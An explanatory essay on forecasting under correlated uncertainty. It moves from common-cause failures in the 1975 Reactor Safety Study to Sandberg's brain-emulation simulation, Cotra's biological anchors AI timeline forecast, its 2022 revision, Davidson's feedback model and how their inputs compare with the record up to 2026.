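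The shutdown system as a whole had also failed once in 659 reactor-years of experience in the United States and abroad, when engineers found it inoperable during a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany. Lewis and colleagues converted this to about six failures per 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. One failure can't establish a rate, but it suggests that an estimate of one in a billion for a common cause was optimistic.

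### What the reviewers concluded and what the regulator did

The commission had set up the review in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. The summary put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. It also compared the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people with the chance of a meteor doing so. Lewis and colleagues found that the summary underemphasized the uncertainties.

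The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low. The team had treated common causes inadequately and might have missed some accidents, but it had also used cautious assumptions from the regulatory process and given operators little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry. The reviewers were sure only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. Lewis said in a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

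The reviewers praised the method and wanted the regulator to use it more, especially for ranking dangers. The method had already exposed a valve problem that was the largest contributor to the risk at one type of reactor, and plants had since dealt with it. But one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience alone could establish.

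The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, thought the reviewers had criticized the study's numbers too harshly. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the results were probably quite pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four.

The commission sided with the reviewers. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but could estimate the absolute chance that a subsystem would fail only with adequate data. This distinction is sensible because an error that affects two designs equally doesn't change which one is rated safer, but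 it is less useful if one design relies more on shared equipment.

### The beta factor

Engineers still needed a way to allow for common causes that they could not list one by one. The engineer Karl Fleming proposed the simplest model of them in the mid-1970s. Its one new number, the beta factor (β), is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. If Q is the total chance that one component fails, the chance that both components of a pair fail is

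βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The first term is the common cause and the second is two independent failures at once. For three components, the second term is cubed. With Q at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Beta factor | Two systems fail together | Three systems fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

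Engineers estimate beta from failure records. If plants with paired pumps report 200 pump failures, and 20 of those came from ten events that each disabled both pumps in a pair, beta is 10%. Such events are rare, so analysts have to pool data from dissimilar plants. The model assumes that a common cause disables every copy, which can overstate the danger when there are three or four copies. More detailed models add numbers such as the chance that a cause which disables two pumps also disables a third. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) set out a framework for this work that the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, later adopted.

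A beta factor is meant for causes that nobody has modelled separately, such as the same maintenance error on every pump. Analysts usually give fires and earthquakes their own trees. Engineers can also keep a cause from reaching both a system and its backup. The regulator adopted new fire rules in 1980, and plants commonly meet them by separating the two sets of cables, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *An Electrical Cable Fire at the Quad Cities Nuclear Plant* explains.

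### What the accident record says

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its history of the study that a major accident rescued the study.

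In 1982 the regulator published a review of 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, which identified 52 events as significant for the risk of core damage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second. The Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but not to the kind that happened at Browns Ferry.

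At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in the 659 reactor-years mentioned above was about 3%. At the highest rate in the study's range, it was 15%. An accident so early suggests that the central estimate was too low, but it is not strong evidence that the range was wrong.

The clearest later example of a common cause came from Fukushima in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, the resulting tsunami flooded most of its diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. In the study's example, the same two sources of power both had to fail.

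The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, in which the study's rate would produce about one core melt. Water-cooled reactors of the type it covered have had four, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima. If the four melts were independent, the study's rate would produce that many or more only about 2% of the time. If they are counted as two accidents, the evidence against the study is much weaker, because two or more would occur about 26% of the time. Judging the forecast therefore also depends on an assumption about independence. Fukushima is only a loose test of the study, which was about American plants.

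### Forecasts without failure data

AI forecasters have no record of hundreds of comparable failures from which to estimate a beta factor. They also cannot justify the confidence that Lewis and colleagues had in expert judgement. The reviewers defended subjective probabilities by pointing to horse racing, where the final odds match the results closely over the long run, but bettors have seen thousands of races. The reviewers advised extra caution where there was no experience, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, and the arrival of human-level AI is closer to that case.

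The size of the effect does not carry over directly to AI timelines either. Suppose that one time in ten, two events are linked so that they either both happen or both fail to happen, and that they are otherwise independent. If each has a chance of one in 1,000, the link makes the joint probability about a hundred times as high. If each has a 50% chance, the joint probability rises only from 25% to 27.5%. Most components of AI timelines have probabilities of roughly that size, so ignoring a weak link between two of them causes little error. The error is larger with more components. If ten such components are all linked in this way one time in ten, the chance that all ten hold rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

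Searching for common causes requires no failure data. Lewis and colleagues listed eight kinds of event that could defeat several safety systems at once, including fires, earthquakes and floods, and wanted engineers to defend against them directly. An AI forecaster could make a similar list, which might include a war over Taiwan and a collapse in investment, and estimate every component with and without each event. The forecaster should make the list before deciding which scenarios matter, because Rasmussen's team looked for common causes mainly in the accidents it already considered likely. If the strength of a link remains unknown, the forecaster can follow the advice that the reviewers gave on the control rods, and that Ferson and colleagues also give, by using bounds instead of a single number and carrying them through to the final answer.

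## A 2014 simulation of when brain emulation could arrive

The Uncertain Future treated hardware and neuroscience as independent. Five years later, Anders Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecast brain emulation from similar components but built some of the links between them into a simulation. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, expected emulation at the earliest when four conditions held:

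1. Computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain in sufficient detail.
2. Some project has the money to buy that much computing power.
3. A technology exists that can scan at least one human brain in the same detail.
4. Neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a working model.

Each run of the simulation draws random values for the unknowns and calculates when hardware, scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrives on the latest of these three dates. The budget only affects how much hardware the project can buy, so it has no separate date.

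### One run of the simulation

The first draw sets how finely the program must copy the brain. Sandberg used the levels of detail from a 2008 roadmap he wrote with Nick Bostrom. He centred the distribution on a detailed simulation of cells' electrical behaviour, which a workshop of experts had favoured, with a spread of about one level. The level determines how many parts the simulation contains, such as neurons, synapses or molecules, and how much computing each part needs.

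The simulation draws the computing budget from a log-uniform distribution between $1 million and $1 billion, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion. As in the 2009 calculator, the budget stays fixed throughout each run.

Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, to historical data on computing power per dollar that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. Each run resamples the data points, using some twice and others not at all, and fits a new curve. For 2100, the middle 90% of the curves range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar. The top of that range is physically absurd, because a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at one of the limits Sandberg cites, about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. These extreme values probably have little effect on the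 estimated dates, since computing power beyond what the brain needs doesn't make emulation arrive any sooner.

In the simulation, serious research on scanning begins sometime in the 30 years after 2014. Success then takes an average of 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10, and the program turns any negative delay into a positive one. Neuroscience starts at the same time but has a larger standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg thought neuroscience was the hardest component to estimate, because nobody will know which past projects it resembles until it is too late for the comparison to help. He also assumed that the problem can be solved, so his results leave out the chance that emulation is impossible in principle.

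As a made-up example, suppose research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 35, and the hardware becomes affordable in 2058. Emulation arrives in 2065, when the neuroscience is ready. If neuroscience took 20 years instead, emulation would arrive in 2058, when the hardware becomes affordable, and even faster neuroscience would make no difference.

### What 100,000 runs gave

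In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. Only 2.4% of these runs succeeded before 2040, while a quarter had succeeded by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. In the other 20% of all runs, computers never became good enough. Including those failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s.

Hardware was the last condition met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. A forecaster who gave only a date could not have distinguished these cases, but Sandberg points out that they would feel very different to people living through them. If hardware comes last, researchers will have emulated smaller animals first, and society will have plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, when computers are already powerful enough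 to run many copies. In the extreme runs, a million dollars would buy billions of emulations on the first day.

### How a "last condition met" rule responds to correlation

Sandberg's rule makes a conjunctive forecast for every year:

P(emulation by year T) = P(hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready by year T)

As in any conjunctive forecast, positive correlation raises the chance of success. Here it raises the chance for every year, which shifts the whole distribution earlier, including the median. Suppose each of the three dates follows a bell curve with a median of 2050 and a standard deviation of 20 years.

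| Correlation between any two dates | All ready by 2030 | All ready by 2050 | All ready by 2070 | Average date of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 60% | 2067 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 25% | 68% | 2062 |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% | 2050 |

If the components have a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster who assumes they are independent would put the average arrival date only five years too late, but would underestimate the chance of an early arrival by a factor of about eight.

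Sandberg linked two pairs of inputs. A single random draw for the level of detail sets both the number of parts to simulate and the computing each part needs, so the two rise together. Scanning and neuroscience also share a start date. If every date in the 30-year range is equally likely, the shared start comes after 15 years on average. If the two dates were drawn independently, the later one would come after 20 years on average.

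The level of detail doesn't affect how difficult scanning or neuroscience is, even though the third condition requires a scan at that level. The 2009 calculator's makers used this link as their main example of dependence. If finer detail made all three conditions harder to meet, and the overall distribution for each stayed the same, the conditions would tend to be late in the same runs, and the last date would on average come earlier than in Sandberg's results. Hardware is most likely to fall short forever when emulation needs very fine detail. With the link, many of the runs with slow neuroscience would be among those failures, and the median would fall further because it counts only the runs that succeed.

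Sandberg suggested adding a feedback between scanning and neuroscience, since progress in each would speed up the other. He also sampled the energy efficiency of computers separately from their price, although he expected the two to improve together. The model ignores the cost of energy, so sampling them separately affects only his estimates of how much power an emulation would use. Those estimates matter because in some runs a single emulation needs more electricity than the world produces. Separate sampling probably overstates energy use in the runs where emulation arrives early, since hardware improved unusually fast in those runs.

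### The choice of computing data

In the first versions of the paper, Sandberg used a different set of computing data, which the economist William Nordhaus had compiled in 2001. Version 1.2 has results for both datasets, and for an exponential curve that never levels off.

| | Nordhaus data, S-curve | Koh and Magee data, S-curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that never succeed | 51% | 20% | None |
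| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2059 | 2064 | 2115 |
| Middle half of dates | 2047–2074 | 2053–2080 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 32% | 56% | Most runs |
| Scanning last | 17% | 8% | Few |
| Neuroscience last | 51% | 35% | Few |

The chance of emulation by 2080 is 60% with the newer data, but it never rises above 49% with the older Nordhaus data. More than half of all runs with the Nordhaus data fail, so the median outcome is that emulation never arrives. This difference is not visible in the medians for successful runs alone, which are close for the two datasets and slightly more favourable with the Nordhaus data.

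The median is earlier partly because the Nordhaus data produce more early successes, with 10% of the successful runs before 2040. The data also imply much less computing power in the long run, so many runs that would have succeeded late in the century, when hardware became sufficient, fail instead and are excluded from the median. A forecast conditional on success can therefore look more optimistic because success has become less likely. Sandberg says the alternative data and curves do not change his conclusions drastically. That is fair for the two conditional medians from the S-curves, but not for the chance of failure or for the exponential curve, which moves the median by half a century.

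### Hanson's objection to a permanent floor

The economist Robin Hanson, responding to an early version, objected to the S-curve because it makes the cost of computing fall to a floor and stay there forever. In the early results, costs came close to that floor by about 2040. In the runs that failed, growing minds in biological bodies would then remain cheaper for eons than running them on manufactured machines. Hanson accepted that physical limits exist and that progress could slow, but he found it very hard to believe that costs would soon stop falling for good while still far above those of biological brains, which seem far from optimal. He added that a project budget that never grows seems to imply the end of economic growth.

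In version 1.2, Sandberg conceded that physical limits do not obviously set a minimum price for computing, since a rich enough civilization could afford vast amounts of it, so he tested an exponential curve, which has no ceiling. This made it certain that the hardware for emulation would eventually arrive, but moved the median from 2064 to 2115. Because an exponential has a constant growth rate, the curve followed the slow long-term trend in the data and did not fit the acceleration after 2000, which the S-curve could.

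The test doesn't settle Hanson's objection, because the exponential removes the floor on costs but also slows progress over the next few decades. A fairer test would start from the recent pace of progress and let it decline gradually without ever reaching zero. The test also keeps the budget fixed. If budgets grew by 3% a year, a project that had a thousandth of the computing power it needed when hardware stopped improving could afford the rest about 234 years later. Most of the failures near that boundary would become late successes, which supports Hanson's view that the "never" comes from the form of the curves. Sandberg warned against treating the 20% as a serious bound and described the dates as largely a product of his own guesses.

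### Where brain emulation stood in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, which was Sandberg's most important unknown. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this a central unresolved question and estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

Mapping the brain's wiring has advanced furthest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent maps of larval zebrafish. In September 2026, researchers released a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which has more than 166,000 neurons and is the largest so far (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). Recording what the neurons do is much harder. Zanichelli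 and colleagues reported that nobody had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

Hardware no longer looks like the most likely obstacle, although it was the last condition to be met in most of Sandberg's successful runs. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, had too few connections per neuron, and relied on wiring guessed from an MRI scan. More computing power would not have supplied the real wiring. When hardware limits large simulations, Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this more to memory and the connections between chips than to raw processing speed. Sandberg had left storage out of his model because he expected it to be sufficient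 many years before processing power was.

No one can yet emulate even a fly's brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly brain steering a virtual body towards food. The simulation largely left out learning and hormonal changes, and the engineers had chosen many of the links between brain and body by hand, according to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team then trained a virtual fly to walk using the wiring of a worm, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is correct. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), after the release of the male fly's map prompted a wave of online demonstrations.

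Some newer projects with similar names have a different aim. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, whose researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). This kind of imaging cannot pick out single neurons.

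Schons estimates that an accurate emulation of a fly or young fish will take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he tentatively expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. His range for the human date overlaps most of Sandberg's. The costs match less well, because Sandberg included no budget for scanning, while Schons calculates that mapping a first human brain would cost about $100 billion if the expected cost for a mouse simply scaled up.

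Even the late 2040s are well after 2032, the median guess for artificial general intelligence in the 2026 survey of security practitioners. Such AI may therefore arrive before emulation and help develop it. Software has already reduced human checking of neuron maps about 80-fold. But Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because researchers still have to preserve, stain and image real tissue, and chemistry and physics limit how fast they can do that.

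## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and how its numbers have held up

Sandberg tried to forecast when a working copy of a brain would exist, while Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how much computing people would need to train an AI. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does, until it performs well on a large amount of data. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a project could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The foundation had about $20 billion and probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, so its view of the timing mattered.

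Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimated when cheaper computing, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make that training affordable, with a median of 2050. Data since then suggest that progress has been much faster than she assumed, mostly because of the component she had spent the least time on.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

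Cotra relied on an estimate by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith of the computing power that would match the brain's abilities. For Open Philanthropy's *Brain computation report*, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods:

- He counted the brain's signals. It has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each handles roughly 0.1 to 2 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that gives about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
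- He took parts of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scaled up to the whole.
- He used physics to look for a ceiling. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP's worth of work erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many FLOP/s.
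- He used the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide to how much it computes.

In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, a summary for Coefficient Giving (the foundation's current name), Carlsmith wrote that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and he put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10^21. He warned that the right software might be very hard to create. His central figure is far below Bostrom's 2 × 10^19, mainly because Carlsmith required only equal performance, not a detailed simulation of the brain's biology.

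### From one brain to six anchors

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computation was 10^15 FLOP/s, and she assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much to run. She then estimated the compute needed to train it from several biological comparisons, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor compares training a model with a person growing up. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than people do. She also ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and gave less probability to everything up to 10^27, reasoning that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. This raised the median to about 10^28.

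For three neural network anchors, she used the formula

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The number of training examples needed grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. The model size Cotra expected, about 3 × 10^14 parameters, would require about 22 trillion examples. If the model runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and spends 32 seconds on each example, training takes about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, close to her median of 10^31 for the short-horizon anchor.

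The number of seconds per example, which she called the horizon length, was her largest source of uncertainty. A model might learn from a few seconds of text at a time, or it might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether it had done well. The three anchors have middle values of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

The genome anchor assumes a model that performs as many operations per second as the others but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^25 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds. Animals about as simple as tiny worms did most of that computation.

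| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight | If the human brain computes ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | Median about 10 times higher |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | About 60 times higher |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | About 10 times higher |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | About 60 times higher |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | About 60 times higher |
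| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Unchanged |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% | – |

The last column follows from Cotra's formulas. In the neural network anchors, the brain estimate counts almost twice, because a larger model takes more computing to run and also has more parameters, so it needs more training examples. Anchors with 80% of the total weight use the same brain estimate, so if it is too low, they are all too low. The evolution anchor is also partly tied to the others, because Cotra estimated a worm's computing from its synapses, at a similar rate per synapse, and reused her adjustment for how AI designs compare with natural ones. Agreement among the anchors is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate measurements would be.

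The overlap between anchors doesn't distort Cotra's arithmetic. She assumed that only one anchor is right, so she multiplied each anchor's distribution by its weight and added the results. Correlation between anchors doesn't change that sum. Correlation does matter within the neural network anchors, and she accounted for it there by tying the number of parameters to the FLOP per second. If the logarithm of the FLOP per second has a standard deviation of 2, these two linked sources give the logarithm of training compute a standard deviation of 3.6. Drawing them independently, as the 2009 calculator would have done, gives 2.6.

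### When a project could afford it

According to *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the forecast, Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. She expected better algorithms to halve the required computing every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that sum to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

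The table below applies these assumptions, with better algorithms halving the compute needed every 2.5 years and GDP growing by 3% a year. The last column includes the gains from algorithms since 2020, so its figures are comparable with the medians above.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP it buys | Equivalent with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
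| 2040 | 3 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 10^33 |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^20 | $490 billion | 2 × 10^32 | 8 × 10^35 |

By 2040, a project could afford the median training compute estimate for the short-horizon anchor. By 2050, it could also afford the genome and medium-horizon medians, but the long-horizon median would still be about 100 times too expensive. Using full distributions for the anchors, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

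*Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that these are chances that the computing is affordable. For the evolution anchor alone, the chance reaches 50% only around 2090 and then barely rises, because Cotra limited how far prices could fall and algorithms could improve. Both limits take effect after about 45 to 50 years, and after that only economic growth raises the chance.

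### Growth without uncertainty

Cotra's distribution for the compute needed for training covers more than 20 powers of ten, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Her growth assumptions were single curves, so if the training requirement were set at exactly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the model would return a single date, around 2045, rather than a range.

The forecast would have been much wider if it had included uncertainty about growth rates. If the yearly growth in budgets, prices and algorithms each had a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude, each component would have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude after 20 years. The standard deviation of the total would be 3.5 orders of magnitude if the three were independent, and 4.9 if each pair had a correlation of 0.5. The anchors' medians differ from one another by about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

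Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could try other growth rates. They could see how changing one number affected the forecast, but not how likely that change was, and her headline probabilities stayed too concentrated.

### The 2022 revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her own median earlier, to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in 2020) and 60% by 2050.

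Her most important reason was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a scientist could do remotely, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the remaining abilities. Such a model could be smaller, and it might learn mostly from short examples because programmers get quick feedback on code. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that simply scaling up language models would be enough.

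She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. At the growth rates she had assumed from 2025 onwards, about 2.5-fold a year in all, correcting a tenfold underestimate moves the forecast two and a half years earlier. One change moved it later, because new research showed that the number of training examples should rise in direct proportion to the number of parameters. Under that rule, a tenfold error in the brain estimate becomes a hundredfold error in the neural network anchors.

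She also now thought her growth curves should depend on one another. If early AI products made money, companies would invest more in chips and research than the old trends implied, and AI might do some of the research itself. When a commenter asked why her probability rose steeply until 2040 and slowly afterwards, she replied that the spending boom could not last for decades unless it led to transformative AI. She was now treating investment as a common cause, which her original model did not do.

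### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built a version of the model in 2023 that included these links. Cotra's curves depend only on the date. In Davidson's model, AI that can do more tasks earns more money and attracts more investment in chips and research. It also does part of the research. Both effects bring better AI sooner, which automates more tasks.

For example, suppose a project needs eight more powers of ten of computing and gains 0.4 powers of ten a year. At that rate, it needs 20 years. If each power of ten gained adds 0.1 to the yearly rate, it needs 11 years. Davidson's actual model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

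The feedback makes the components depend on each other without anyone having to estimate a correlation. In a run where AI becomes useful early, investment, chips and algorithms speed up together. For the remaining unknowns, Davidson used Monte Carlo simulation and set rank correlations between some of the inputs. A rank correlation measures how closely high values of one quantity go with high values of another, whatever the shapes of their distributions. He chose these correlations by judgement, but they were visible and a critic could change them.

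It is less obvious that better algorithms raise spending, because a project that needs less computing could buy less. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that cheaper training leads companies to shift money towards AI if it can readily replace other goods, but to spend less on it if it mainly works alongside them. Epoch AI considers the first case more likely, which would make algorithmic progress and spending positively correlated.

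### The record up to 2026

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections from companies' plans. Astral Codex Ten applies the comparison to Cotra's forecast too. The computing available to a project, adjusted for better algorithms, had been expected to grow 3.6-fold a year, but on Epoch AI's figures it grows 10.7-fold.

The table illustrates the effect of each error using a gap of eleven powers of ten in training compute, roughly the distance from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, to the medium-horizon median. It keeps every growth rate constant, although no real budget could grow at a constant rate for decades.

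| Assumption | Computing, growth per year | Algorithms, gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 20 |
| Only computing corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 16 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 12 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 11 |

Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, instead of 2043. Correcting the inputs moved the date by 13 years, more than adding the feedback loop had.

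Cotra was close on both the price of computing and the willingness to spend. The remaining error in her computing forecast came largely from the length of training runs, which she had left out and which companies increased. Her figure of $1 billion for 2025 looks somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* put that year's largest run at $380 million, though its 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion includes her figure. Growth in training computing may slow. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites a trend of 4.5-fold a year and projects closer to 3.5-fold, or possibly much less.

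Superforecasters did worse than Cotra here. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median superforecaster in a 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run up to 2024 to cost $35 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The superforecasters' medians also implied that the price of computing would halve only every 4.1 years and that spending would double every 8.4 years. At those rates, the amount of computing that developers could buy would grow by 29% a year, when the actual figure was around 260%.

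**Algorithms.** Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years, because researchers can make progress more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a model with broad abilities. A threefold gain each year means a halving every seven and a half months. Measured against that rate in halvings per year, about 30% of her error came from her own adjustment and 70% from the study. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy.

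The threefold figure is less certain than a price or a budget. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms, so the component covers nearly every gain that does not come from hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the combined effect of one group of known improvements to language models. It attributes a factor of two or three to a design that activates only part of the model at a time, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes combined, and perhaps another two to tricks that earlier studies missed. Together these give a factor of nine at most, which equals two years of progress at threefold a year. The rest must come from other kinds of improvement or from the way people measure the total.

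Astral Codex Ten calls it unfortunate that Cotra's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one, but luck may not fully explain this. Commercial success pays for longer training runs and for the researchers and experiments that improve algorithms, so anyone who underestimates that success will probably underestimate several components together. One episode can't prove this, but a model with independent growth rates would have given such a run of errors too low a probability.

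### What the 2009 calculator's users would have got wrong

The same record is also relevant to The Uncertain Future. Gordon Moore had expected chips to reach a fundamental limit between 2015 and 2025, but they kept improving. Pat Gelsinger's prediction that Moore's law would last through 2029 still has three years to run, but in 2023, as Intel's chief executive, he said that doubling was taking closer to three years. Kurzweil was partly right that new technology would take over, since AI companies moved from general-purpose processors to specialised chips. But computing prices fell more slowly than the rate The Uncertain Future quoted. Doubling every eighteen months would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 2,600 between 2009 and 2026. Doubling every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, multiplies it by about 110, which is 23 times less.

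The calculator's fixed budget produced an error in the other direction. Epoch AI extrapolated growth of about 58% a year from its $380 million figure, which gives roughly $600 million for 2026. That is 20 times the calculator's middle figure of $30 million, and spending 20 times as much increases the available computing by as much as about eleven years of falling prices would. The true gap is larger, because the calculator's budget covers buying the computers outright, while the cost of a training run covers only a few months of their use.

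A user who accepted both figures would have been nearly right about the computing available in 2026, but only because the errors happened to cancel. They will stop cancelling if budgets keep growing faster than prices fall. On the same extrapolation, the largest budget in 2040 would be a thousand times that of 2025, and a calculator that held spending constant would leave out the equivalent of another 25 years of hardware progress.

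### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

The growth record doesn't test the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that produced the 2009 calculator, rejected them in a 2021 essay that called biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AI programs work so differently that one can infer almost nothing about the resources a program will need from those a brain consumes. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

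Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. Evolution produced human intelligence, so the computing needed for a search on that scale is a plausible upper limit, and Cotra gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough. This answers someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky, who thought it would come sooner than the model implied, because an upper limit doesn't rule out early dates.

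Astral Codex Ten finds that the shift to new methods Yudkowsky predicted had not happened by early 2026, and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. But Yudkowsky argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s if either existing methods succeeded quickly or researchers found better ones. The first possibility now looks likely, so he was probably right that Cotra's forecast was too late. Her model covered only one route to AI, and she had said that it therefore understated the chance of AI at later dates.

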